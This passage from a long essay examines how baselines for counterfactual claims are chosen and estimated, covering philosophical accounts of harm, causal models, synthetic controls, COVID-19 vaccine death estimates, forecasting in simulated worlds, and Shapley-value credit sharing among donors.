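A *historical baseline* uses the actual past instead of an imagined world. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends the view that an event harms a person if it causes that person to be worse off than before. Knight's victim could breathe freely before Knight seized him, and Knight's hands caused the change, so it doesn't matter what Knight or anyone else would have done next. This is the view's main appeal, since people can often check what happened before and nobody can change it.

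The weakness of comparing before and after is that people's lives are usually changing anyway. Immerman describes a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but the treatment helped. Zhou's version avoids this objection because it counts only what the event caused, and the disease caused the decline. Immerman's next case is harder for Zhou. Someone pushes you out of the path of a car, and you fall and skin your knee. The push caused you to be worse off than you were a moment earlier, though it saved your life. Zhou can reply that his account concerns harm in some respect, and a skinned knee is certainly a harm in that sense. But this leaves open how to weigh the knee against the life, and counting the life requires imagining the crash that the push prevented.

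The historical baseline also leaves out benefits that a person never receives. Vincent was presumably happier after Angela pressed 99 than he had been before the experiment, so by the historical standard she did him no harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of the historical view in 1990 but had rejected it by 2011, as Rabenberg notes in *Harm*. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, keeps the comparison with the past but adds a second kind of harm, the presence of ill-being, which needs no comparison. On this account, someone who has been in pain since birth can suffer harm without having lost anything.

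A speaker can exploit a historical baseline through timing. For example, an official who opens a clinic while deaths are already falling can credit the clinic with the fall. Zhou's requirement that the event cause the change makes this harder, but he deliberately leaves open which theory of causation is correct, so the official and an auditor can still argue about that.

Some baselines depend on duty instead. On what Immerman calls the moral minimum account, you harm people if you leave them worse off than they would have been had you done exactly what you were obliged to do. He objects that a parent may have a duty to throw a rock at a dog about to attack a toddler, but the rock still harms the dog. People can also negotiate their obligations. If the clinic's contract had set a target of 95 deaths instead of 70, the same result would have put the operator 15 lives ahead instead of 10 behind.

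### A default written into the definition

The computer scientists Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) tried to make the choice explicit in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They wanted a definition of harm precise enough for regulating autonomous systems. They describe a situation with a causal model, a list of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. One variable is the outcome, and a function u gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. They also add a *default utility*, d, which represents how well off the person ought to be for the purposes of the comparison.

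Suppose that an event X took the value x and the outcome was o. The event harmed the person if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** u(o) < d. The person ended up below the default.
- **H2:** There is another value x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The harm is *strict* if a third condition also holds:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would really have followed from x′. The alternative would not have turned out worse.

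The meaning of "caused" matters most here. They use a definition on which x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if changing x to x′, while holding some of the other variables at their actual values where necessary, would have produced o′. The cause must also contain no superfluous parts. Their test case for preemption is one in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive.

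Let H be 1 if Batman has a heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits him. S is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, K is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and D is 1 if he is dead. The equations are:

- S = H
- K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0, and otherwise K = 0
- D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1, and otherwise D = 0

In the actual case, H, C, S and D are all 1 and K is 0, since Batman was already dead when the cannonball struck him. Changing H to 0 makes S = 0. The cannonball then kills him, so K = 1 and D = 1. He dies either way, so there is no harm on the counterfactual comparative account. But if H changes to 0 while K keeps its actual value of 0, then D = 0 and Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, which satisfies H2 as long as being alive is better for him than being dead. If the default is being alive, H1 holds too, and the heart attack harmed him. The harm is strict, because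 the cannonball would have left him no better off. Paul's murder has the same structure, with Rivaille in place of the cannonball, so the definition gives the answer most people expect.

H1 separates harm from failing to benefit. Nobody owes Robin a set of golf clubs, so the default is not having them, and he is no worse off than that if Batman keeps them. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, the default could include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. H2 prevents us from counting every outcome below the default as harm. Good health may be the default for a patient whose disease surgeons can relieve only for a time, but a successful operation does not harm that patient, because no alternative would have gone better.

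Beckers and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how to choose the default. They regard this as a strength, because people disagree about what the default should be. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe, where nobody expects one. So anyone who can lower the default can stop an action from counting as harm, as a restaurant chain might by persuading everyone that tips are a gift.

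A speaker can also leave options out of the model. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that injures its driver, Bob, by swerving into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The manufacturer has given the car only two options in such an emergency, carrying on or hitting the fence. Since carrying on would have been worse, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm is strict.

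Immerman objects to any view on which killing a doomed person in exactly the way he was about to die is a great harm, while killing him slightly less painfully is no harm at all. Under H3, strict harm has a similar jump. If Paul's killer causes the same death that Rivaille would have, the harm is strict. If he causes a slightly less painful death and his only alternative was to hold back, he still harms Paul, but not strictly.

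### Saying "rather than"

In the symposium, Sinnott-Armstrong agrees with Norcross that basic moral facts are comparisons. On his view, which he calls *contrastivism*, a speaker should state the comparison without saying which alternative is the appropriate one. For example, it was good of Agent to rescue nine people rather than eight or fewer, but bad of her to rescue nine rather than ten. Both statements are true regardless of who is talking or to whom. He suspends judgement on whether the rescue was good apart from any comparison.

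Norcross finds it hard to see much difference between this view and his own. Both hold that a sentence like "the rescue was good" is short for a comparison, and Norcross would willingly replace his word "appropriate" with Sinnott-Armstrong's "relevant". He prefers his own version because it brings out how far communication depends on shared expectations. The two views are close as theories of meaning, but they differ in what they let people assert. Norcross allows the short sentence, which a self-interested speaker needs, wherever the context supplies the comparison, while Sinnott-Armstrong will assert only the long sentence that states it.

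In the clinic example, most people who hear "the clinic saved 20 lives" will assume that 20 people would otherwise have died. If the operator has to say "20 fewer people died than last year", listeners can see that nobody has told them what would have happened without the clinic. "Ten lives saved compared with no clinic" and "five lost compared with two ambulances" name different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, and the operator has to change the words to switch between them. All the other views let a speaker adjust something without saying so, whether it is the audience's expectations, the point at which an act begins or the level of a default.

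Immerman objects that contrastivism makes almost any act a harm compared with something and a benefit compared with something else. A gruesome murder, for example, benefits the victim compared with a more gruesome one. This objection has some force against a theory of harm, since most people want to say that the murder was simply a harm. It has much less force as a worry about manipulation, because a murderer who must say "I benefited her, compared with killing her more slowly" reveals what is wrong with the claim. The defence lawyer's trick fails for the same reason once the lawyer has to name the alternatives, since killing three people was good compared with killing five but bad compared with killing nobody.

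Contrastive statements are less useful to someone who wants a plain answer. A donor who asks whether to give $1,000 will learn that she should give it rather than $100, but should not give it rather than $10,000. Sinnott-Armstrong admits that this may disappoint her. She does learn how $1,000 compares with her other options, and she can then decide how much to give.

Speakers can still mislead by stopping before they have listed every alternative. Agent might mention the eight people she could have rescued but not the ten. If we ask her to list every option she had, in order, her preferred baseline no longer matters. But the list may be incomplete, as in the example of Bob's car, where the manufacturer drew up the list and left out the option Bob cared about. An outsider can notice a missing option and add it. It is harder to catch a speaker who names the right alternative but misjudges what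 it would have led to.

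## How can anyone know what would have happened?

Once the health authority in the hypothetical town has chosen "no clinic" as its baseline, someone still has to estimate how many people would have died without the clinic. Of the methods for doing this, a lottery requires the fewest assumptions. Matching and synthetic control require more, and a mathematical model or an expert's judgement may have no untreated case to check against.

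### Control groups chosen by lot

Suppose a health ministry can afford clinics for 20 of 40 towns and draws lots. Over the next year the towns with clinics average 80 deaths each and the others average 90. That gap of 10 has two parts:

observed gap = average effect of the clinics + gap that would have existed anyway

A lottery makes the second part zero on average, because only luck separates the two groups, but in any single draw it will be somewhat above or below zero. If deaths vary between towns with a standard deviation of 12, the gap has a standard error of 12 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 3.8. The results are therefore compatible with a true effect of about 3 to 17 lives per town.

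The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock goes a little too far when he says in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that with a control group "you don't need the counterfactuals anymore". The lottery gives an average for 20 towns but doesn't show what would have happened in any one of them. It also works only if the clinics have no effect on the control towns. If some patients from the control towns take the bus to a town with a clinic, and deaths in the control towns fall to 88 as a result, the measured effect shrinks from 10 to 8. If the new clinics hire doctors away from the control towns, deaths there rise and the clinics look more effective than they are.

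### Matching on what the records show

Governments seldom choose clinic sites at random. An evaluator can instead look for towns without a clinic that resemble the town with one, and use their average outcome as the baseline. An evaluator who uses this method, called matching, assumes that towns with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same outcomes without a clinic.

Suppose the evaluator finds five towns with the same population, age profile, income and falling death rate, with an average of 85 deaths. The clinic then appears to have saved 5 lives. But the authority built it in this town because the doctor was retiring, and the five matched towns still have their doctors. Without a doctor or a clinic, 90 people would have died, so the clinic actually saved 10 lives, twice the estimate. Adding fifty more towns with doctors would make the estimate more precise but no more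 accurate. The evaluator can correct the error by also matching on whether a town has a doctor, but only if someone thinks to do so and there are records to check.

No test on the recorded data can rule out a hidden difference like this one, but an evaluator can work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. The estimate of 5 lives saved would fall to zero if, for some unrecorded reason, the clinic's town would have had 5 fewer deaths a year than its matches even without the clinic.

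### A synthetic control worked by hand

Sometimes no single untreated case is similar enough, but a mixture of several is. A forest was losing 2% of its trees a year before the government protected it. Two unprotected forests, which the method calls donors, were losing 3% and 1%. The evaluator looks for a weight w on the first donor, with the rest on the second, that reproduces the protected forest's earlier loss:

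3w + 1(1 − w) = 2, so w = ½

After the protection starts, the donors lose 4% and 1.6% a year. The same mixture now gives

½ × 4 + ½ × 1.6 = 2.8

so the estimate is that the forest would have lost 2.8% a year without protection. It actually loses 2.3%, and the effect is 0.5 percentage points. In a forest of 10,000 hectares, that is 50 hectares saved in the first year. Other baselines built from the same figures give very different answers.

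| What stands in for the unprotected forest | Estimated yearly loss without protection | Loss prevented, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Its own past | 2.0% | −0.3 |
| The first donor | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| The second donor | 1.6% | −0.7 |
| Half of each donor | 2.8% | 0.5 |

The method assumes that whatever raised losses in the donors, such as a higher price for beef, would have raised them by the same amount in the protected forest as in the mixture. Matching one earlier figure is weak evidence for this. Suppose the evaluator adds a third donor that lost 2% a year before and 2.2% afterwards. Putting all the weight on that donor also reproduces the earlier 2% exactly, but protection then appears to have increased losses by 0.1 points. Different mixtures of the three donors can match the earlier figure exactly and give any effect from −0.1 to 0.5 points. A longer record narrows the choice, because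 a mixture that has matched the forest's losses through ten years of droughts and price swings is less likely to have done so by luck.

A long record does not help if something new happens to only one of the forests. If the government also built a road into the protected forest that year, then without protection loggers would have cut more there than in the donors, and the 0.5 points understates what protection achieved. Spillovers can also distort the estimate. Suppose loggers expelled from the protected forest moved to the first donor and caused 0.4 points of its 4% loss. Without them the mixture would have lost 2.6%, so the true effect is 0.3 points.

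Evaluators can check the method by treating each donor as the protected forest and building a mixture for it from the other donors. Nobody protected the donors, so the estimated effects should be close to zero. If many of them are as large as half a point, the result for the protected forest could easily be noise. Two donors are too few for this check, but researchers who use synthetic controls to test forest carbon credits often have many more.

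### How many lives did COVID-19 vaccines save?

When nearly every country starts vaccinating within months of the others, researchers have few unvaccinated countries for comparison and must rely more on models. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated the pandemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 if the officially reported deaths are right, and 19.8 million if excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal years, are a better guide. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, estimated 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Their period covers all of Watson and colleagues' year and about three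 more, so its length cannot explain why their estimate is lower.

| Watson and colleagues' estimates for the first year, in millions | Deaths without vaccines | Deaths with vaccines | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reported deaths | 18.1 | 3.7 | 14.4 |
| Fitted to excess deaths | 31.4 | 11.6 | 19.8 |

Even the actual outcome is uncertain here, because many countries register deaths poorly. But most of the disagreement with the lower figure comes from the baseline. Even if all 2.5 million deaths that Ioannidis and colleagues think vaccines prevented had fallen in the first year, adding them to the 3.7 million would give only 6.2 million deaths without vaccines, about a third of the 18.1 million in the table.

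To model a world without vaccines, Watson and colleagues first estimated from each country's deaths how fast the virus would have spread at each moment if nobody had been immune. That rate reflects lockdowns, masks and how much people mixed. They then simulated the epidemic again with the same rates but no vaccines. In this baseline, a government that reopened because most adults had been vaccinated still reopens on the same day, even though no one is vaccinated. The estimated benefit is therefore largest in countries that vaccinated quickly and relaxed their rules, and smaller in places like New Zealand, where strict controls carry over into the baseline.

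The simulation assumes that people would have behaved the same without vaccines, whereas the no-action baseline includes their response to the absence of vaccines. Many governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer and many people would have stayed at home, so fewer would have died than in the simulation. Measured against that baseline, part of the vaccines' benefit would be open schools instead of lives saved. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends heavily on the counterfactual chosen, and that restrictions, behaviour and the virus itself would probably have developed differently. They say they made no adjustment because these differences are so hard to predict. Their 95% interval for the higher figure, 19.1 to 20.4 million, doesn't include this uncertainty, because it comes from varying the estimated rates of spread and the effectiveness of the vaccines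 while keeping behaviour the same.

Vaccines also protect people who haven't had them, by slowing the spread and keeping hospitals from overflowing, but Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of the 19.8 million to direct protection. Leaving out the indirect benefits would therefore leave most of the gap in place. The rest depends on how many of the vaccinated would have caught the virus without protection, and how many of those would have died. The 31.4 million deaths in the simulation amount to about 0.5% of the 6.3 billion people it covers. To reach that total, everyone would have had to catch the virus once that year if it killed one in 200 of those infected, or twice if it killed one in 400. An estimate as low as 2.5 million requires assuming a much less deadly virus, far fewer unprotected infections, or some of each.

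Some evidence on this point counts against the high figure. Watson and colleagues used the same relationship between age and risk of death in every country, and in Iraq and Sudan their simulation ran out of people to infect before it could reproduce the estimated excess deaths. Either the death estimates for those countries were too high or the assumptions about the disease and the vaccines were wrong.

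The low figure also has problems. Ioannidis and colleagues add up the protection of separate groups, divided by age and by whether people were vaccinated before or after their first infection. This sum leaves out the infections that one person's vaccination prevents in others. The low figure is also hard to reconcile with a third model, described in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, which used reported deaths to estimate that vaccines had prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021. Both totals could be right only if those 12 countries received most of the world's benefit.

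The two teams' ranges do not come close to overlapping, so at least one is far too narrow. In all three models, vaccines saved millions of lives. Any figure for how many millions should be quoted with a description of the assumed world without vaccines.

### Events that happened only once

The vaccine modellers could at least fit their assumptions to 185 epidemics, whereas the Soviet Union collapsed only once. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think so, while liberals tended to think it would have collapsed anyway, if anything sooner. The answers followed political ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure it.

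The experts agreed that Reagan might have been absent, since everyone knew that a gunman had nearly killed him in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have followed. Tetlock compares this kind of argument to experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group". Neither side had much reason for confidence. Tetlock recalls that in the 1980s hardly anyone on the left or the right expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet afterwards both sides could explain them.

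People also differ in how far they let an imagined history diverge from the real one. Some say that if Hitler had died in the First World War, there would have been no Nazi government and no Second World War. Others reply that a different right-wing leader would have taken over and that Europe was unstable enough for a war anyway. Charity founders who are sure that nobody else would have done their work often have the same disagreement with critics who are sure that somebody would have.

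Asking people to think harder about the alternatives has mixed results. In Tetlock's research, forecasters who considered other ways events could have turned out were better at remembering what they had originally predicted, so hindsight misled them less. But when Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to imagine the ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, the probabilities people gave added up to much more than one. Each story seemed plausible on its own, and people gave too much weight to too many of them. Asking experts to describe in detail how a crisis might have ended is therefore likely to inflate their estimates of the danger.

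Tetlock suggests an indirect way to judge such claims. Before the invasion of Iraq, researchers could have asked forecasters what would happen if the United States invaded and what would happen if it did not. Because the United States did invade, the first set of forecasts could be scored, and the people who did well might deserve more trust about the second. The political scientist Robert Axelrod thought this would work only where both questions require the same knowledge. Someone who misjudged what Washington would do might still be right about how Iraqis would react. Tetlock's two questions are both mainly about Iraq, so they nearly meet Axelrod's condition. But knowing how a country responds to an invasion may be little help in predicting how its dictator would have fared without one.

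### Scoring answers in simulated worlds

A computer game can be saved, changed and played again, so it can show what would have happened otherwise, which history never does. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used this in FOCUS, a programme on counterfactual forecasting. Organisations draw lessons from their failures by judging what would have worked better, but IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted at the time that hardly anyone had measured whether such judgements were accurate. Hundreds of participants predicted outcomes in complex simulations, including the strategy game Civilization 5, where they might have to say whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. IARPA now says that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but it gives no accuracy figures.

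In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) tested ways of combining people's answers to what-if questions. They put people into groups of three, trained them on one of five simulations and gave them 12 hours over six days to answer 18 questions. Averaging each member's earlier estimates along with the final ones did slightly better than any other method they tried. Weighting members by how confident their teammates were in them made the answers slightly worse.

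The results are less encouraging when researchers have to discover how a simulated world works. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme in which research teams studied four artificial societies whose designers knew exactly what caused what. The two teams that took part throughout could run experiments and request data that no social scientist could get from a real country. They never found more than 27% of the true causal links in any society, and at most 43% of the links they proposed were real. Between 4% and 75% of their predictions fell within the acceptable range, depending on the test. Naugle and colleagues found no evidence that collecting more data helped.

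Researchers have begun to give such tests to AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) copied a saved game of Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization, changed one thing, and let the copy run on. The change either turned one civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 pieces of gold. All nine language models in the main comparison forecast the altered world better when told about the change than when not told. The forecasts could still be poor. In a separate test of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the average squared error was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 on questions about the republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. These were small pilots with models from 2025.

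Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who become good at reasoning about simulated worlds will reason better about the real one. A forecaster can learn the rules of Freeciv, and its computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, but no one has a comparable set of rules for working out what the Soviet Union would have done.

### Is there always a fact to find?

If a game uses random numbers, copies of the same saved file, altered in the same way, can end in war on one run and in peace on the next. A single run therefore can't settle what would have happened. Lee and colleagues suggest running the altered world many times and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs. Those frequencies would then be the only answer to what would have happened.

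In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), the philosopher Alan Hájek imagines a woman who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. Suppose that, if she had gone to the pub, somebody would later have tossed a coin. Hájek thinks it is laughable to insist that the coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, because either might have happened. The same goes for who would have won the next lottery and which sperm would have fertilised which egg, and so for who would have been born in later generations.

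Hájek argues that even if the world has no real chance in it and everything follows from the laws of nature, "if she had gone to the pub" is still too vague to fix what comes next. She could have arrived at 17 milliseconds past the second or at 18, and over the centuries even that difference might change who is born. Specifying the exact millisecond would not be enough, because the rest of history depends on the state of the whole world.

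Other philosophers hold that one complete history would always have followed, even if nobody could ever know which. If they are right, an evaluator who cannot find the baseline is merely ignorant of it, whereas Hájek holds that a sufficiently detailed baseline doesn't exist. Holland's notation requires such a baseline to exist, since Y<sub>c</sub>(u) stands for a single definite outcome.

For most evaluations this matters less than it seems to. Hájek is attacking a moral theory that compares the consequences of actions until the end of history, and he allows that some less specific claims about what would have happened may be true. One way to rescue such comparisons, which he considers, is to use probabilities. The baseline then becomes an average over the ways things might have gone:

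V(baseline) = p<sub>1</sub>V(b<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>V(b<sub>2</sub>) + …

If the town without its clinic had a 25% chance of 84 deaths, a 50% chance of 90 and a 25% chance of 96, the expected number is 90. With the clinic, the town had 80 deaths, which is 10 fewer, although the difference could have been as small as 4 or as large as 16. A town's deaths come from many separate risks that partly offset one another, so the average is usually close to a possible outcome.

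The average is a poorer guide when the outcome depends on a single event. Hájek imagines a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that billions of people will die if it lands heads. Someone who stops him cannot truthfully say that billions would otherwise have died, only that there was an even chance of it. The expected number of deaths in the baseline is half the number the device would kill if triggered, but the device would actually have killed either that full number or no one.

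## Who gets the credit when several actors were needed?

It can be hard to say who achieved a result that took more than one actor, even when everyone agrees on what would have happened without each actor's contribution. Suppose two foundations, A and B, share the cost of a project worth 100, and the project would have failed if either had not contributed. Without A there is no project, so A's impact is 100. The same is true of B, so the two impacts sum to 200.

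Now suppose either foundation would have paid for the whole project if the other had not. Without A, B would have funded it, so A's impact is 0, just as Paul's killer had no impact because Rivaille was waiting. B's impact is 0 for the same reason. The impacts sum to 0, although the project produced 100.

### Why the separate impacts don't add up

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends these figures. The essay comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. In its main example, a woman called Victoria hears about the movement from one organisation, finds good animal charities through another, and gives them $1 million. She would not have given the money to effective charities if either organisation had been missing. The essay argues that Victoria and the two organisations can each correctly claim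 an impact of $1 million, but that it is a mistake to add the three claims together.

Each claim uses a different baseline. Victoria's is a world in which both organisations exist and she gives nothing, while each organisation's is a world with Victoria but without that organisation. To measure what the three achieved together, we have to compare the actual world with one in which none of them acted, and the difference is $1 million.

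The essay is right about the arithmetic, but people do add these figures up. A foundation that rewarded all three for their impact would pay for the same $1 million three times. If it used the same rule for the project that either A or B could have funded alone, it would pay them nothing. Anyone who wants to divide a reward, or to say how much of a movement's success each member produced, needs shares that add up to the total.

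### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed such a division in 1953. Let N be the set of all n participants, and let v(S) be the value that a group S would produce if nobody else took part. Imagine that the participants join one at a time and that each receives whatever value it adds on joining. The Shapley value is the average of what a participant receives over every possible order:

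φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include participant i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of all n! arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! orders, and the participants after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

With two foundations there are only two orders.

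| Order of joining | A adds, if the project needs both | B adds, if the project needs both | A adds, if either is enough | B adds, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each foundation gets 50 in both cases, and the shares add up to 100. Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the properties that Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, list:

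- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the value that everyone produces together.
- Symmetry: two participants who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: a participant who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: a participant's share of two projects combined is the sum of its shares of each.

The proof breaks v into simple parts. Each part is worth a fixed amount if every member of a certain group takes part, and nothing otherwise. Outsiders get none of that amount because they add nothing, and symmetry and efficiency require the members to divide it equally. Additivity then requires each actor's credit to be the sum of its shares, so only one division is possible. The project that either foundation could fund has three parts: 100 if A takes part, 100 if B takes part, and −100 if both do, which removes the double count. A gets 100 from its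 own part, nothing from B's, and −50 from the joint one, for a total of 50, as before.

A's share is 50 in both cases, but if A pulls out, the world loses 100 in one case and nothing in the other, a difference that matters to anyone making a decision.

### The case for using shares in philanthropy

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, urges charitable donors to use Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a large $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a different $1,000 project that produces 10. If they fund the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If they fund the small ones, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, but together they produce 20 units. Donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact will therefore choose the worse outcome. Alice and Bob's Shapley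 values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so donors who maximise their Shapley values will choose the better outcome.

Sempere also objects that, under counterfactual reasoning, people get more credit when they treat others' actions as fixed. Alice might wait for Bob to give to the large project, then credit herself with all 15 units. Shapley values average each person's contribution over every order in which people could join, so Alice gets no extra credit for giving last.

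GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, faced a similar problem in 2014 and described it in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. It wanted SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, to raise $6.3 million that season. A donor who preferred a target of $8.3 million told GiveWell that they planned to give SCI $1 million. If GiveWell took this gift into account, it would direct $1 million less to SCI from other donors, and the total would stay at $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing and given at the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million.

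GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the figure that ignored the donor's plans and the figure that made full use of them. It thought that ignoring the plans would be unfair to its audience, and that making full use of them would discourage donors from sharing their plans in future. The midpoint is also the average of the result when GiveWell adjusts last and the result when the donor does, which resembles Shapley's method of averaging over the orders in which actors join.

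Sempere later analysed this dilemma too. With two participants, the Shapley formula gives each what it could have produced alone plus half of what they gain by cooperating. But the result depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money, and GiveWell and the donor put different values on a dollar for SCI. The equal split is also a choice. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's post, suggested weighting the two sides by the money behind them, $3.3 million against $1 million, which would put the target at about $6.5 million.

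### When somebody else would have paid anyway

Shapley values can be a bad guide for someone still deciding what to do. A donor has $5,000 for one of two projects. The popular project saves three lives and can use only $5,000, which another donor is 99.9% certain to provide anyway. The neglected project saves one life and will get no money from anyone else. Since either donor could fund the popular project alone, each would have a Shapley value of 1.5 lives for it, compared with 1 life for the neglected project. A donor who wants the larger share will therefore choose the popular project.

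If the donor chooses the popular project, three people live. If the donor chooses the neglected project, one person certainly lives and the other three almost certainly do, for an expected total of 3.997 lives. The donor's counterfactual impact is 0.003 lives for the popular project and 1 life for the neglected one, so this measure ranks the projects correctly.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests using Shapley values only where the other participants' decisions are still "live", according to the discussion under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay in favour of sharing credit. Decisions that others have already made then belong in the baseline. Here, that puts the other donor's likely gift in the baseline and leaves only one participant. With one participant, the Shapley value is the same as counterfactual impact, which is why Ord's rule gives the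 right answer in this case.

The trouble can also arise when no one has decided yet. Suppose two donors have $5,000 each and can choose between the popular and the neglected project. If they go by their Shapley value for the project they fund, both choose the popular one, because switching would cut a donor's share from 1.5 lives to 1. As a result, three people live. If they go by counterfactual impact, each sees that a second gift to the popular project would achieve nothing, so one of them funds the neglected project and four people live.

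| What the two donors choose between | Best possible total | Total if both go by counterfactual impact | Total if both go by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large project or two small ones | 20 units | 15 or 20 units | 20 units |
| A popular project or a neglected one | 4 lives | 4 lives | 3 lives |

If Alice and Bob each try to maximize their own counterfactual impact, they can end up with either of two totals, depending on which projects they have already chosen. If both have chosen the large project, neither will leave alone, because that would cut their own impact from 15 to 10. They also have no reason to move if they have chosen the two small projects.

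Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, describe the same trade-off in general terms. They consider people who choose which resources to use and then share the resulting cost or revenue. An outcome is stable if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Giving each person their marginal contribution, which is their counterfactual impact on the total, always makes the best outcome stable, but the payments may not add up to the total. Shapley values always add up to the total and ensure that some outcome is stable, but that outcome may be poor.

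Even when the best outcome is stable, people may settle on a worse one that is also stable. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) compares the worst stable outcomes under different cost-sharing rules. In one setting, a rule found by computer did 1.17 times better on this measure than the Shapley value and 1.45 times better than marginal contribution. Someone worried about the worst case in that setting would therefore prefer the computed rule, then Shapley, then marginal contribution.

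### Counting what people could have done instead

Defenders of Shapley values can answer that these examples define v too narrowly, as what a group would produce on the project it ended up funding, and that v should be the most the group could have produced on any project. Each of the two undecided donors could have saved 3 lives alone. If both fund the popular project, each still has a share of 1.5. If they split up, each has a share of 2, because a donor adds 3 lives when joining first and 1 when joining second. With v defined this way, the donors get larger shares when they save more lives in total.

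This is true whenever the values of the smaller groups stay fixed. The value of the whole group, v(N), appears only once in each participant's formula, with a weight of 1/n. With three participants, a plan that raises the total by 12 therefore raises each share by 4, so nobody can gain by choosing a worse plan.

The same correction deals with a well-known case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Philosophy Now retells. Four people can save a hundred others, but only if all four take part, and one of the four could go elsewhere and save fifty alone. An equal share of the hundred is only 25, so a rescuer who went by equal shares would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would die. The Shapley value takes the rescuer's alternative into account. This rescuer joins last in a quarter of the possible joining orders, adding 100 lives, and adds 50 in the rest, for an average of 62.5. Going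 elsewhere is worth only 50, so the rescuer should stay.

A donor who knows how much good each joint plan would do can choose the best plan without calculating anyone's share of the credit. When a commenter made a similar point under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism*, the author agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund and edited the essay.

The essay's worry about careless counterfactual reasoning still applies despite this concession. It imagines three teams that could each work on a vaccine, with independent 50% chances of success, where a working vaccine is worth three times what a team costs. If each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, it estimates a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Each then expects a return of 0.375 on a cost of 1, so none of them starts, although a single team working alone would have had an expected return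 of 1.5. A commenter replied that the teams had used a false baseline, since each had assumed that the others would try. The commenter added that teams with the same goals can talk and agree on how many should try.

Counterfactual impact is therefore the better guide to a decision, provided it accounts for how other people will respond. People who can coordinate should compare joint plans. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit for something that has already happened, when the shares must add up to the total and no choice still depends on them.

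If participants know in advance that they will be paid according to their shares of the credit, those shares affect their choices. *Compensation Design* (2026) considers an organiser with a fixed budget and participants whose costs are private. It shows that paying Shapley values may leave no stable outcome, because whoever takes part, someone would do better by joining or dropping out.

### Shares need a baseline too

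The Shapley value divides the difference between what everyone produced together and what would have happened without any of them, v(N) − v(∅). Basteck and Huettner set v(∅) to zero by definition, as mathematicians usually do, but the world without any participants is still a baseline. Suppose the clinic in the hypothetical town needed both the health authority's money and a charity's nurses. If 90 people would have died without either, the clinic saved 10 lives and each partner gets credit for 5. If the partners use last year's 100 deaths as the baseline, each gets credit for 10, so neither has a reason to challenge that choice.

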